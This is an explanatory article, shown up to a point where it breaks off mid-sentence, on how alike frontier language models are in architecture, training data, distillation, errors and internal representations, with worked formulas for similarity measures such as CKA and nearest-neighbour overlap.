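# Measured convergence and correlated errors among frontier language models

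## What it means for AI models to be alike, and why people ask

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. It produces whole answers by repeatedly choosing from those probabilities. A small number of companies train the most capable models, called frontier models. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes GPT, Google makes Gemini, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek make Qwen and the DeepSeek series. Homogeneity is how alike such models are. A claim of homogeneity needs to specify in what respect, because two models can have the same design and the same training text and still fail on different questions.

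Similarity between models matters to anyone who relies on more than one. If two models share blind spots, one will miss the same errors as the other when checking its work. Similar models also give their users a narrower range of ideas and phrasings. Similarity alone does not show that the models share goals, good or bad.

### How developers build a language model

Current language models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple computing units. The connections between units have strengths, called weights or parameters, that change during training. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets the computation at one point in a text use information from the text before it.

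Developers begin by collecting and cleaning an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout this text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not behave like an assistant until it has gone through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimization then makes it more likely to give the better of two candidate answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that people like or that a program can check, as in mathematics and code.

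The Allen Institute for AI publishes every step of this process for its Olmo models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The team trained several models from the resulting base model. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, on different data. Another variant, RL-Zero, skipped the first two steps. Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, roughly 47 for the base model and nine for post-training. Models that share a base in this way therefore have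 most of their training computation in common, even if users notice differences between them.

Models from one developer with a common lineage form a model family. A lineage can also span companies, because a developer can train a new model on the outputs of another company's model, which is called distillation. Outsiders often cannot tell when this has happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the public knows little about how companies develop most of the advanced models.

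### Four levels of likeness

Models can be alike in their components, representations, mistakes or open-ended answers, and each kind of similarity requires different evidence.

Components are what the developer puts into a model, including the architecture (the layout of the network) and the training data. The main source of information about them is the developer's technical report, where the developer publishes one.

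Representations are the intermediate results a network computes on the way to an answer. Each layer turns the input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Two models will hardly ever produce the same numbers for the same sentence, since the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Researchers instead look for a common pattern, such as whether both models place "dog" near "wolf" and far from "invoice". This requires access to a model's internal states, which developers of closed models do not give.

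Comparing models' mistakes requires only questions with known answers and permission to put them to the models. Accuracy figures are not enough, because two models that each get 90 percent right may miss the same questions or entirely different ones. That overlap is what matters to someone who uses one model to check the other. Whether models from rival developers give the same wrong answers has to be measured.

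Open-ended requests have no answer key. If a thousand people ask for a short story or a café name, the question is how much the replies vary, both when one model answers repeatedly and when different models answer the same request.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey dozens of similarity measures and sort them into representational ones, which compare internal states, and functional ones, which compare outputs (in their survey, the outputs of classifiers). They also work out how the two relate. If two models give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final step that converts the last representation into an answer accounts for the whole difference. But models with similar outputs can still have very different representations. Models that agree on one set of questions may also disagree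 on the next, because almost any two competent models will agree on easy questions.

### Alike in one respect, different in another

In the plainest demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that is tiny by present standards. Each copy was trained on the same examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same architecture and pretraining, and differed only in the random starting values of the small output layer that produces the answer and in the random batching of examples during fine-tuning, as *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) notes.

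The copies performed almost identically on the ordinary test questions, with accuracies between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object trade places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these cases ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent. Some copies had learned to use sentence structure, while others in effect compared the words in the two sentences and ignored their order, a shortcut that barely lowered their accuracy on the ordinary test. McCoy and colleagues suspect that a network like BERT can fit its training data about equally well in many ways, and that chance determines which one it learns.

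Chance does not always matter this much. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 complete pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Apart from a few outliers, the runs developed in highly consistent ways. A finer measure does show some differences, however. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the full next-token probability distributions of models from this collection using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions.

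The models first grew rapidly more alike, while they were learning little more than word frequencies. They moved sharply apart between roughly the 256th and 2,000th training steps, as they began to use context, and then slowly became more alike again. The larger models converged faster in this last phase, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Every model's predictions improved throughout, so models can become less alike even as each gets better at prediction. The models continued to differ most on rare words, and finished further apart on them than they had started.

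Models built from different components can also behave alike. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 training snapshots of transformers and two rival architectures, Mamba and RWKV, trained on two text collections. The models' word-level predictions changed in much the same order, and three simple quantities accounted for up to 98 percent of the variation: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. However, these results cover next-word prediction and are only weak evidence about whether finished assistants would get the same hard question wrong.

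A model's answers can also fail to reflect the information in its internal states, so a base model and its post-trained version can carry much the same information about a text and give opposite verdicts on it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the models' internal states, separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average. It had the opposite effect when the models judged true and false statements with and without negation. Probes could distinguish true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly until post-training corrected them.

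### Where the question came from

In AI safety, the question goes back to 2020, when the researcher Evan Hubinger proposed homogeneity as a dimension of AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems become dramatically more powerful and change society. Until then, most of the debate had been about how fast takeoff would be and whether it would come in jumps. Hubinger asked how similar deployed AIs are likely to be to one another. The possibilities range from a world with a single AI, or many copies of it, to a world of AIs from very different training regimes. Homogeneity is separate from speed and continuity, because a slow, smooth takeoff with many competing organizations would still be homogeneous if they all built basically the same thing.

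Hubinger expected AI models to be alike, mainly for economic reasons. Training a model costs far more than running it, so its owner would deploy and adapt copies rather than train new models from scratch. Most other organizations would buy or license existing models, and competitors that trained their own would copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. The argument matters mainly because it extends to alignment, meaning whether a system does what its makers intend. If AIs are alike in that respect, either all of them are safe or none are.

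Readers challenged that step in the comments. One expected learning algorithms to be alike but trained models to differ, because fine-tuning can turn a common starting point into more or less a different model even if everyone uses the same method. Another said that any claim of homogeneity should specify what is homogeneous, and predicted similar algorithms but different fine-tuning data. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly directs it at a task and leaves its alignment unchanged. The BERT experiment supports the readers' narrower point that models can differ despite a shared method, since its models differed even with identical data. But it tested grammar in a small network, so it can't settle what happens to goals in a large one.

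Another comment compared AIs to the fighter aircraft of the Second World War. The Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Zero each had their strengths, but all were metal-skinned monoplanes with propellers, because rivals at the same task settle on similar designs. Someone replied that this depends on the reference class, since fighter planes resemble each other more than vehicles in general do.

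Computer scientists who study automated decisions had a related worry. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for cases where one algorithm guides the choices of many separate firms or agencies. The term comes from farming, where a single pathogen can ruin a crop that every field grows. They show that sharing a more accurate algorithm can do harm even in normal times, not only during the rare shocks that the farming analogy suggests.

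In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a shared algorithm, which is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used its own independent ranking instead, it would usually get its first choice. Under mild conditions, the first choice from an independent ranking is better on average than the second choice from an equally accurate shared ranking.

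Now suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between the two methods. Write U_A or U_H for the expected value of the first hire when that firm uses the algorithm or its human evaluator, and U_AH for the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second its evaluator, and so on. Indifference means

U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH.

The left side is also the two firms' combined result when both use the algorithm. If both kept their evaluators, the total would be U_H + U_HH, which is larger because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm were slightly more accurate, each firm would do better by adopting it whatever the other did, though both would gain if neither did. The loss may be modest in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound on it for one class of hiring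 markets and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

Companies seldom run exactly the same program, and *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea of monoculture to systems that are merely built in similar ways. It also shifted attention from the firms to the people they judge. Its component-sharing hypothesis is that if deployed systems share training data or an underlying model, more people will be failed by every one of them, a result the paper calls "outcome homogenization". A 2021 report on foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks), also led by Rishi Bommasani, had already used "homogenization" for machine learning's convergence on a few methods. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) traces the first wave of that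 convergence to the rise of deep learning around 2015.

The measure is the observed share of people whom all the systems fail, divided by the share expected if failures were independent, which is the product of the individual failure rates. Suppose two screening tools each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly reject the same 1 percent. If the real figure is 3 percent, the ratio is 3. Without the division, inaccurate systems would look alike just because they fail often.

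The hypothesis held up fairly well for shared data. Bommasani and colleagues used credit and census records to train models for different tasks, either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same source. Using the same records generally produced more shared failure, with exceptions, even though error rates hardly differed. The results for shared models were less consistent. Among text classifiers built on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, those that left the base model unchanged failed together most, as predicted. Two other ways of adapting it produced about the same amount of shared failure, although one leaves 99.92 percent of the base model's parameters unchanged and the other alters them all. On photographs of celebrities, classifiers trained from scratch shared more failures than those built on CLIP, a pretrained vision model, the reverse of the prediction. Bommasani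 and colleagues suspect that the from-scratch classifiers, having no other data, had all learned the quirks of that one photo collection, whereas CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers built on it from doing so.

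## Shared architectures, training data and distillation

Bommasani and colleagues chose what their classifiers had in common and then counted the shared failures, but it is hard to find out what frontier models share. They may have similar network designs or training text, and some may have been trained on the outputs of other companies' models.

### How a decoder-only transformer works

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough to describe completely, and most later language models follow its basic design. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) explains how its smallest version works. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 common character sequences. The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second vector for the token's position. It has vectors for only 1,024 positions, so it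 can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

The vectors then pass through 12 blocks with the same layout. Each block begins with attention. From every token's current vector, the model computes a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it multiplies that token's query with the keys of the same token and all earlier ones, divides by the square root of the vectors' length d, and turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1:

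weight of token j = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(q_i · k_m / √d).

The weighted average of the values is the information that token i takes from its context. Several attention "heads" compute such averages in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. No token can use information from later ones, so the model can be trained to predict every next token in a text without access to the answer.

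A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. After the last block, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

With vocabulary size V, vector length E, maximum context P and L blocks, the number of parameters is

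W = E(V + P) + L(12E² + 13E) + 2E,

or 124,439,808 for the smallest GPT-2. Attention accounts for 4E² of the 12E² in each block, and the feed-forward layer for the other 8E². The formula also works for GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020. With 96 blocks, vectors of 12,288 numbers and a context of 2,048 tokens, it gives 174.6 billion parameters, and OpenAI's own figure is 175 billion. GPT-3 was essentially GPT-2 with bigger numbers.

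### From GPT-3 to the open-weight models of 2026

Comparisons with today's models have to rely mostly on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that GPT-2 is structurally similar to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, which came out five to six years later. The newer models still alternate attention and feed-forward layers, but developers have changed the internal design of both.

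GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter to process every token. Most leading open-weight models are now mixtures of experts. They replace the single feed-forward layer in a block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 896 experts per layer. Each token goes to 16 of them and to two more that always run, so only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token.

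Attention changed because it is expensive. The model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Developers have found several ways to save:

- In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values.
- Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores a compressed version of the keys and values.
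- Sliding-window attention looks back only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.
- Sparse attention searches the whole text but reads only a selection, often 2,048 tokens.
- Recurrent layers, such as Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, fold everything so far into a memory of fixed size, from which the model can no longer retrieve individual tokens.

A hybrid model combines two or more kinds of attention, usually in different layers. Most models now use rotary position encoding instead of adding a learned vector for each position. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that their product reflects the distance between two tokens. Some layers use no position encoding.

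The table compares GPT-3 with six later models. Most of the details come from the fact sheets in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* and from *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey by Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026).

| Model | Dense or mixture of experts | Attention | Position encoding | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | Dense, 175B parameters | Multi-head, alternating full and local layers | Learned, absolute | Yes, by current definitions |
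| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, 2025) | Mixture, 22B of 235B active | Grouped-query | Rotary | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, 2025) | Mixture, 17B of 400B active | Grouped-query, three local layers to one full | Rotary in local layers, none in full ones | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba, August 2026) | Dense, 27B | Three Gated DeltaNet layers to one grouped-query | Partial rotary | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta, October 2026) | Mixture, 42B of 816B active | Grouped-query, 46 sliding-window and 16 full layers | Rotary in local layers, none in full ones | Yes |
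| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral, October 2026) | Mixture, 52B of 1T active | Latent and sparse in all 72 layers | Rotary type in three layers of four, none in the fourth | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, November 2026) | Mixture, 104B of 2.8T active | 69 Kimi Delta layers, 24 latent and sparse | None | Yes |

Some recent designs depart further from GPT-3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that alternates two kinds of compressed attention to make a million-token context practical. One kind merges the keys and values of every few tokens into a single entry and reads only some of the entries. The model's successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), splits its 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder of 20 each, so the term "decoder-only" describes it only loosely. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice for every token. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*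 (2026) describes a Korean model that keeps its predecessor's 48-layer backbone and tokenizer but more than doubles the number of experts, adds linear attention and drops position encoding altogether.

All the models in the table still write one token at a time. Diffusion language models, which start from a rough or blank passage and refine many tokens at once, would be a bigger departure. Tan and colleagues' survey covers only models that write token by token, so it can't show how common diffusion models have become.

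The table has no row for Claude, Gemini or a recent flagship GPT, because their developers do not publish the details. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the architecture, model size, hardware, dataset and training method, citing competition and safety. In August 2025 the company released two open-weight models, gpt-oss. Outsiders can work out the architecture from the weights, but as Stoltz and colleagues note, the model card describes the training data only as trillions of tokens with a focus on science and technology, coding and general knowledge. It is common for outsiders to be able to inspect a downloadable model's design but not know what text it was trained on unless the developer describes it.

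### The same web, filtered differently

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that copies large parts of the web and gives the archive away. According to *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3's developers started from 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text, and nearly all language models since have used much the same procedure. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 trained on 14 to 36 trillion, roughly 50 to 120 times as many.

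A raw web crawl contains a lot of menus, spam and duplicates. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) compares seven large public corpora that different teams filtered from Common Crawl, including C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb. All the teams extracted text from the web pages, discarded unsuitable pages with simple rules and removed duplicates. Some also used a classifier to select high-quality text. The teams also borrow from each other. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared four existing corpora, found that models trained on RefinedWeb did best, and adopted RefinedWeb's rules for its own corpus.

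A classifier can identify fairly reliably which of the seven corpora a passage came from. Filtering choices create detectable differences in the text, even when every team starts from the same archive.

To measure overlap directly, researchers count the documents that two corpora share. The answer depends on which corpus is the denominator:

overlap of A with B = (documents in both) / (documents in A).

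An overlap percentage means little unless the reader knows which dataset it is a percentage of. If dataset A has one million documents, dataset B has ten million and they share half a million, then B contains 50 percent of A, but A contains only 5 percent of B. *FinGPT* (2023) reports that 65 percent of the web addresses in one Finnish corpus from Common Crawl were also in a second, larger corpus, while 29 percent of the larger corpus's addresses were in the first.

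The same web address can have different text in the two corpora, because the two Finnish teams extracted it with different software. In a sample of 100,000 shared addresses, 73 percent of the five-word sequences in the first corpus's version also appeared in the second's, and 84 percent of those in the second's appeared in the first's. Exact matching can also miss shared material. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that documents from C4 made up only 0.04 percent of mC4-en, although mC4-en is only ten times larger and draws on a superset of the same crawls. Formatting differences probably explain the low figure. The same paper traced half of the unique documents in another corpus, RedPajama, to C4.

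Near-duplicate matching avoids this problem. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) pooled each language's main public web corpora for Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, and treated two documents as duplicates if their estimated similarity was at least 0.8. Removing the duplicates shrank the Arabic pool by 41 percent, from 300.9 to 177.8 billion tokens. The Turkish pool shrank by 45 percent and the Hindi pool by about 42 percent.

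Some of this overlap exists because one corpus was built from another. The largest shared block in Arabic, more than nine billion tokens, is between C4 and CulturaX, which draws partly on the multilingual version of C4. Other corpora overlap very little. Among the Arabic sources, 98.5 percent of a collection of PDF files remained after deduplication, as did 94 percent of ArabicWeb24, a web corpus with its own filtering. The other sources retained between 53 and 65 percent. These rates depend partly on the order in which the sources are processed, because the procedure keeps the first copy it finds.

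Other specialised collections also overlap little with large existing corpora. About nine in ten of the German academic web pages and PDFs in *RefinedGAW* (2026) have no likely match in three large German corpora. Langlais and colleagues assembled two trillion tokens of openly licensed or public-domain text, such as old books, government records and scientific papers. When they compared it with the thousand largest web domains in FineWeb, less than 2 percent of pages overlapped.

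Document overlap can also understate how similar two corpora are. Two random halves of the same website would share no documents, but a model would learn much the same from either.

Quality filtering could make developers' training data more similar. Alrashed and Orabona suggest treating overlap between corpora as a sign of quality, because a page that several teams chose to keep is probably good. They trained models of 1.46 billion parameters on Arabic documents that appear in at least two corpora. These scored 0.161 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 0.154 for models trained on the best single corpus. The gain and the models are both small, but any developer that follows the advice will favour text its competitors already have.

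### Private, licensed and synthetic text

The web's usefulness as a common source may be shrinking. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4 and that 5 percent was fully blocked. The blocks disproportionately affect well-maintained sources. Developers who want such text increasingly have to pay for it or find a substitute.

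Private data should make models less alike. For example, OpenAI can train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and no competitor has those conversations. Licensed data can make models more or less alike. An exclusive contract gives one developer text that the others lack, but publishers often prefer to sell the same material to several developers, as Reddit did in 2024 when it licensed its posts to both Google and OpenAI.

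The effect of synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train others, depends on who owns the model that generated it. A developer that trains on text from its own earlier models passes on their tendencies, which could preserve differences between companies. If several developers train on text from the same outside model, its tendencies spread to all of their models. Outsiders do not know how much of each kind of text developers use, so they cannot tell which effect is larger.

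### Distillation

Distillation is the most direct way for one model to become like another. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher and the one that learns is the student. If the student's developer can see the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

D(x) = Σ_v p_T(v | x) · log [ p_T(v | x) / p_S(v | x) ].

Here x is the text so far, v ranges over the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to v as the next token. The value is zero only if the two models' probabilities match exactly. The teacher's probabilities give the student far more information than ordinary text does, because they cover all the words to which the teacher gave a high probability, including wrong ones.

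Companies that sell access to a model often return only its text, but a competitor can still collect the answers and use them for supervised fine-tuning. The competitor's model then learns to reproduce the original model's mistakes as well, unless someone filters them out.

Most distillation is routine and happens inside one company, which uses it to make a smaller, cheaper version of a large model. Distillation also works across architectures. Tan and colleagues describe methods that convert a model with ordinary attention into one made mostly of recurrent layers. One method trains the recurrent student to imitate the original, then restores ordinary attention in one layer at a time and measures how much each change reduces the student's divergence from the original. The resulting model has a different architecture but is designed to behave much like the original, so a difference in architecture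 is poor evidence that two models learned independently.

Some links between companies' models are public. In January 2025 DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had fine-tuned on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. Other developers start from a competitor's weights, which makes the two models even more closely related than distillation does. Nous Research, an American company, built its Arete model by fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, and Fireworks, also American, trained Kimi K3 further to shorten its reasoning.

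Undisclosed copying is much harder to establish. Stoltz and colleagues recount that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of having "inappropriately" copied GPT-4o's outputs after DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o at a reported 5 percent of the training cost. The copying remains an allegation, and resemblance between the two models would not prove it. The web has been full of chatbot-written text since ChatGPT's release in 2022, so a developer can train on a competitor's outputs without intending to.

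### Experiments on the causes of likeness

Models that share training data may be alike for other reasons. To test whether sharing causes similarity, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks and varied what each pair of networks had in common. They compared the networks' representations with centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA computes how similar any two test inputs are within each network, then measures how closely the two networks' sets of similarities match, with a maximum score of 1.

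In the first set of experiments, the two networks in a pair had the same architecture and learned the same task from datasets of the same size. Only the proportion of shared examples changed, from none to all. The networks were image classifiers, a network that compressed and reconstructed images, and small GPT-style language models trained on Shakespeare or simple children's stories. For each setting, the team trained ten pairs of image networks or six pairs of language models, each from a different random seed. The CKA score rose steadily as the overlap grew, both on data like the training set and on unfamiliar data. The image-reconstruction network was a partial exception, perhaps because it was too small to learn much.

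Next they varied the task. In one version, the two networks shared only some categories of images or some collections of text. Again, networks that shared more usually had more similar representations, although two of the image classifiers showed the opposite trend on familiar data. Networks with more categories in common also had more examples in common, so this version could not separate the effect of shared categories from that of shared examples.

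The team therefore made a dataset of 800,000 images, each with a shape, a digit and a color. Both networks in a pair saw the same images, and only the labels differed. At the lowest level of task overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two of the three features, with one in common. At the highest, both learned all three. Similarity again rose with task overlap, even though the images were the same at every level.

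This is good evidence that the task matters, but the labels also became much more detailed, from eight or ten categories at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. Learning a more detailed task could itself make representations more alike, whether or not the other network learned the same task.

Li and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. The higher figure for tasks does not show that tasks matter more than data, because one quantity can reveal a lot about another while having only a small effect on it. The figure for tasks also comes from one type of image classifier, whereas the other two are averages over several types of network.

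The study offers a plausible mechanism for frontier models but little evidence of how large its effect is. Each network was small enough to fit on a single graphics card, and the team never compared different architectures. CKA also has no agreed threshold for "very similar", and Laubrock's tests showed that models with much the same internal information can still give different answers.

### More or less alike since 2020?

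The architectures of leading open-weight models have converged at the coarsest level, though not necessarily in their details. Tan and colleagues list eleven of the strongest such models as of September 2026. Ten activate only part of their parameters for each token, as mixtures of experts do, and all eleven keep some attention layers that can retrieve individual earlier tokens.

Tan and colleagues conclude that attention designs are becoming more varied. They examined 59 releases from 14 model families between 2022 and September 2026 and could classify 58. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 in 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 in 2026. Developers have not all moved in the same direction. The Chinese company MiniMax went from a hybrid with recurrent layers to plain grouped-query attention, and then to sparse attention.

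The count depends on a hand-picked set of releases, and its starting date excludes GPT-3, which already alternated full and local attention and would count as a hybrid under the survey's definition. A rising share of hybrids means that individual models mix more mechanisms, but if most developers settle on similar mixtures, they could be converging again.

Open-weight developers increasingly assemble different models from the same published parts. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 138 models, of which 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative and another 36 use attention from the latent-attention family. New ideas also spread quickly. DeepSeek used its own form of sparse attention in V3.2 at the end of 2025, and within a year Z.ai, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot AI and Mistral had all adopted it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines it with Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention.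 A research model from the data company Datology uses Qwen3's layout and DeepSeek-V4's tokenizer.

It is unclear how much any of this affects behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues found parallels between transformers and two rival architectures, which suggests that the choice of attention may matter less than expected. Studies of wrong answers test more directly whether models with the same architecture err on the same questions.

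There is no comparable trend to report for training data. Common Crawl was a main source in 2020 and still is for the models whose developers describe their data. Since then, the total amount of training text has grown enormously, as have the incentives to add private, licensed and synthetic material. Overlap measurements cover public corpora, but a developer may use only part of a corpus, repeat some documents many times or add its own sources. A proper comparison of two models' training data would require both final mixtures, which the leading closed developers do not publish.

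## Similarity of internal representations

Models with different designs and training data may organise information in much the same way. Li and colleagues found that sharing data or tasks made the representations of small networks more alike. Studies of larger models have mostly measured similarity without controlling its causes. They give two models the same inputs and compare the resulting vectors. Much of this work compares language models with vision models, so it is only indirect evidence of how similar rival language models are.

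### Comparing vectors without shared coordinates

Comparing two models' vectors number by number does not work, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Reordering the units and rearranging the connections to the next layer to match does not change the model's behavior.

Larger changes to a model's internal vectors can also leave its behaviour unchanged. Suppose a layer produces the vector h and the next step multiplies it by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix V, replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹ gives the same result, because WV⁻¹Vh = Wh. Many models also have vectors with different numbers of coordinates, so their coordinates cannot be paired one to one.

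*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a direct comparison of two models' vectors can fail. The paper studies embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that a search engine can find related texts. The models GTE and GTR both produce vectors of 768 numbers. When they encoded the same text, the cosine similarity between their vectors averaged only 0.04, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 means that they are unrelated.

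Researchers therefore compare relations between inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Li and colleagues used, does this with all pairs of inputs at once. For n inputs, let K_A be the n × n table of similarities in model A, in which entry (i, j) is the inner product of A's vectors for inputs i and j. K_B is the same table for model B. The tables have the same size even if the models' vectors do not. After subtracting the average vector from each model's vectors, which gives the centered tables K̄_A and K̄_B,

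CKA(A, B) = Σ_ij K̄_A(i,j) K̄_B(i,j) / √( Σ_ij K̄_A(i,j)² · Σ_ij K̄_B(i,j)² ).

The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating one model's vectors or multiplying them all by the same number does not affect it, but stretching them more in some directions than in others changes it. Two networks can therefore compute identical outputs and still score below 1.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input i, let N_A(i) be the k inputs closest to it in model A, and N_B(i) the k closest in model B. The overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

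overlap(A, B) = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average. The measure depends only on which inputs are close to each other, not on the actual distances.

As a small example, suppose that each of two models represents five words by a single number, and that k = 2.

| Word | Number in A | Two nearest in A | Number in B | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
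| dog | 0 | wolf, cat | 0 | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | 1 | dog, cat | 4 | invoice, cat | 1 |
| cat | 3 | wolf, dog | 1 | dog, wolf | 2 |
| receipt | 8 | invoice, cat | 9 | invoice, wolf | 1 |
| invoice | 10 | receipt, cat | 6 | wolf, receipt | 1 |

The models share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for unrelated models. With k = 1, they have the same nearest neighbour only for "receipt" ("invoice" in both), so the overlap falls to 0.2, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. CKA on the same numbers is 0.62. Whether these two models count as similar depends on the measure and on k, and much of the debate about real models is about the same choices.

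### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) began the current debate. It proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared representation, even when their architectures, training objectives and kinds of data differ. On this view, a photograph and its caption record the same event, so a model that learns from photographs and one that learns from text should, if both are good enough, arrive at the same statistical model of the world behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

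Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on a range of image tasks and measured their neighbour overlap on photographs of places. The models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

More surprisingly, Huh and colleagues found similarities between vision models and language models. They gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours were the same in both. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models, and those that overlapped more also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. The overlap reached only 0.16, which is far above the chance level of about 0.01 for the 1,024 pairs but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

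Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is that models now learn many tasks at once, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. The second is that large models have more capacity, so they are more likely to get close to the best representation, if there is one, while small models may end up with different substitutes. The third is simplicity bias. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and there are fewer of those. Li and colleagues' experiments give the first explanation some support in small networks. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers share preferences and hardware and so build similar models, and none of the three explanations rules out this more mundane cause.

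There is also a mathematical argument. Consider a model that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. In an idealised setting, its best representation f satisfies

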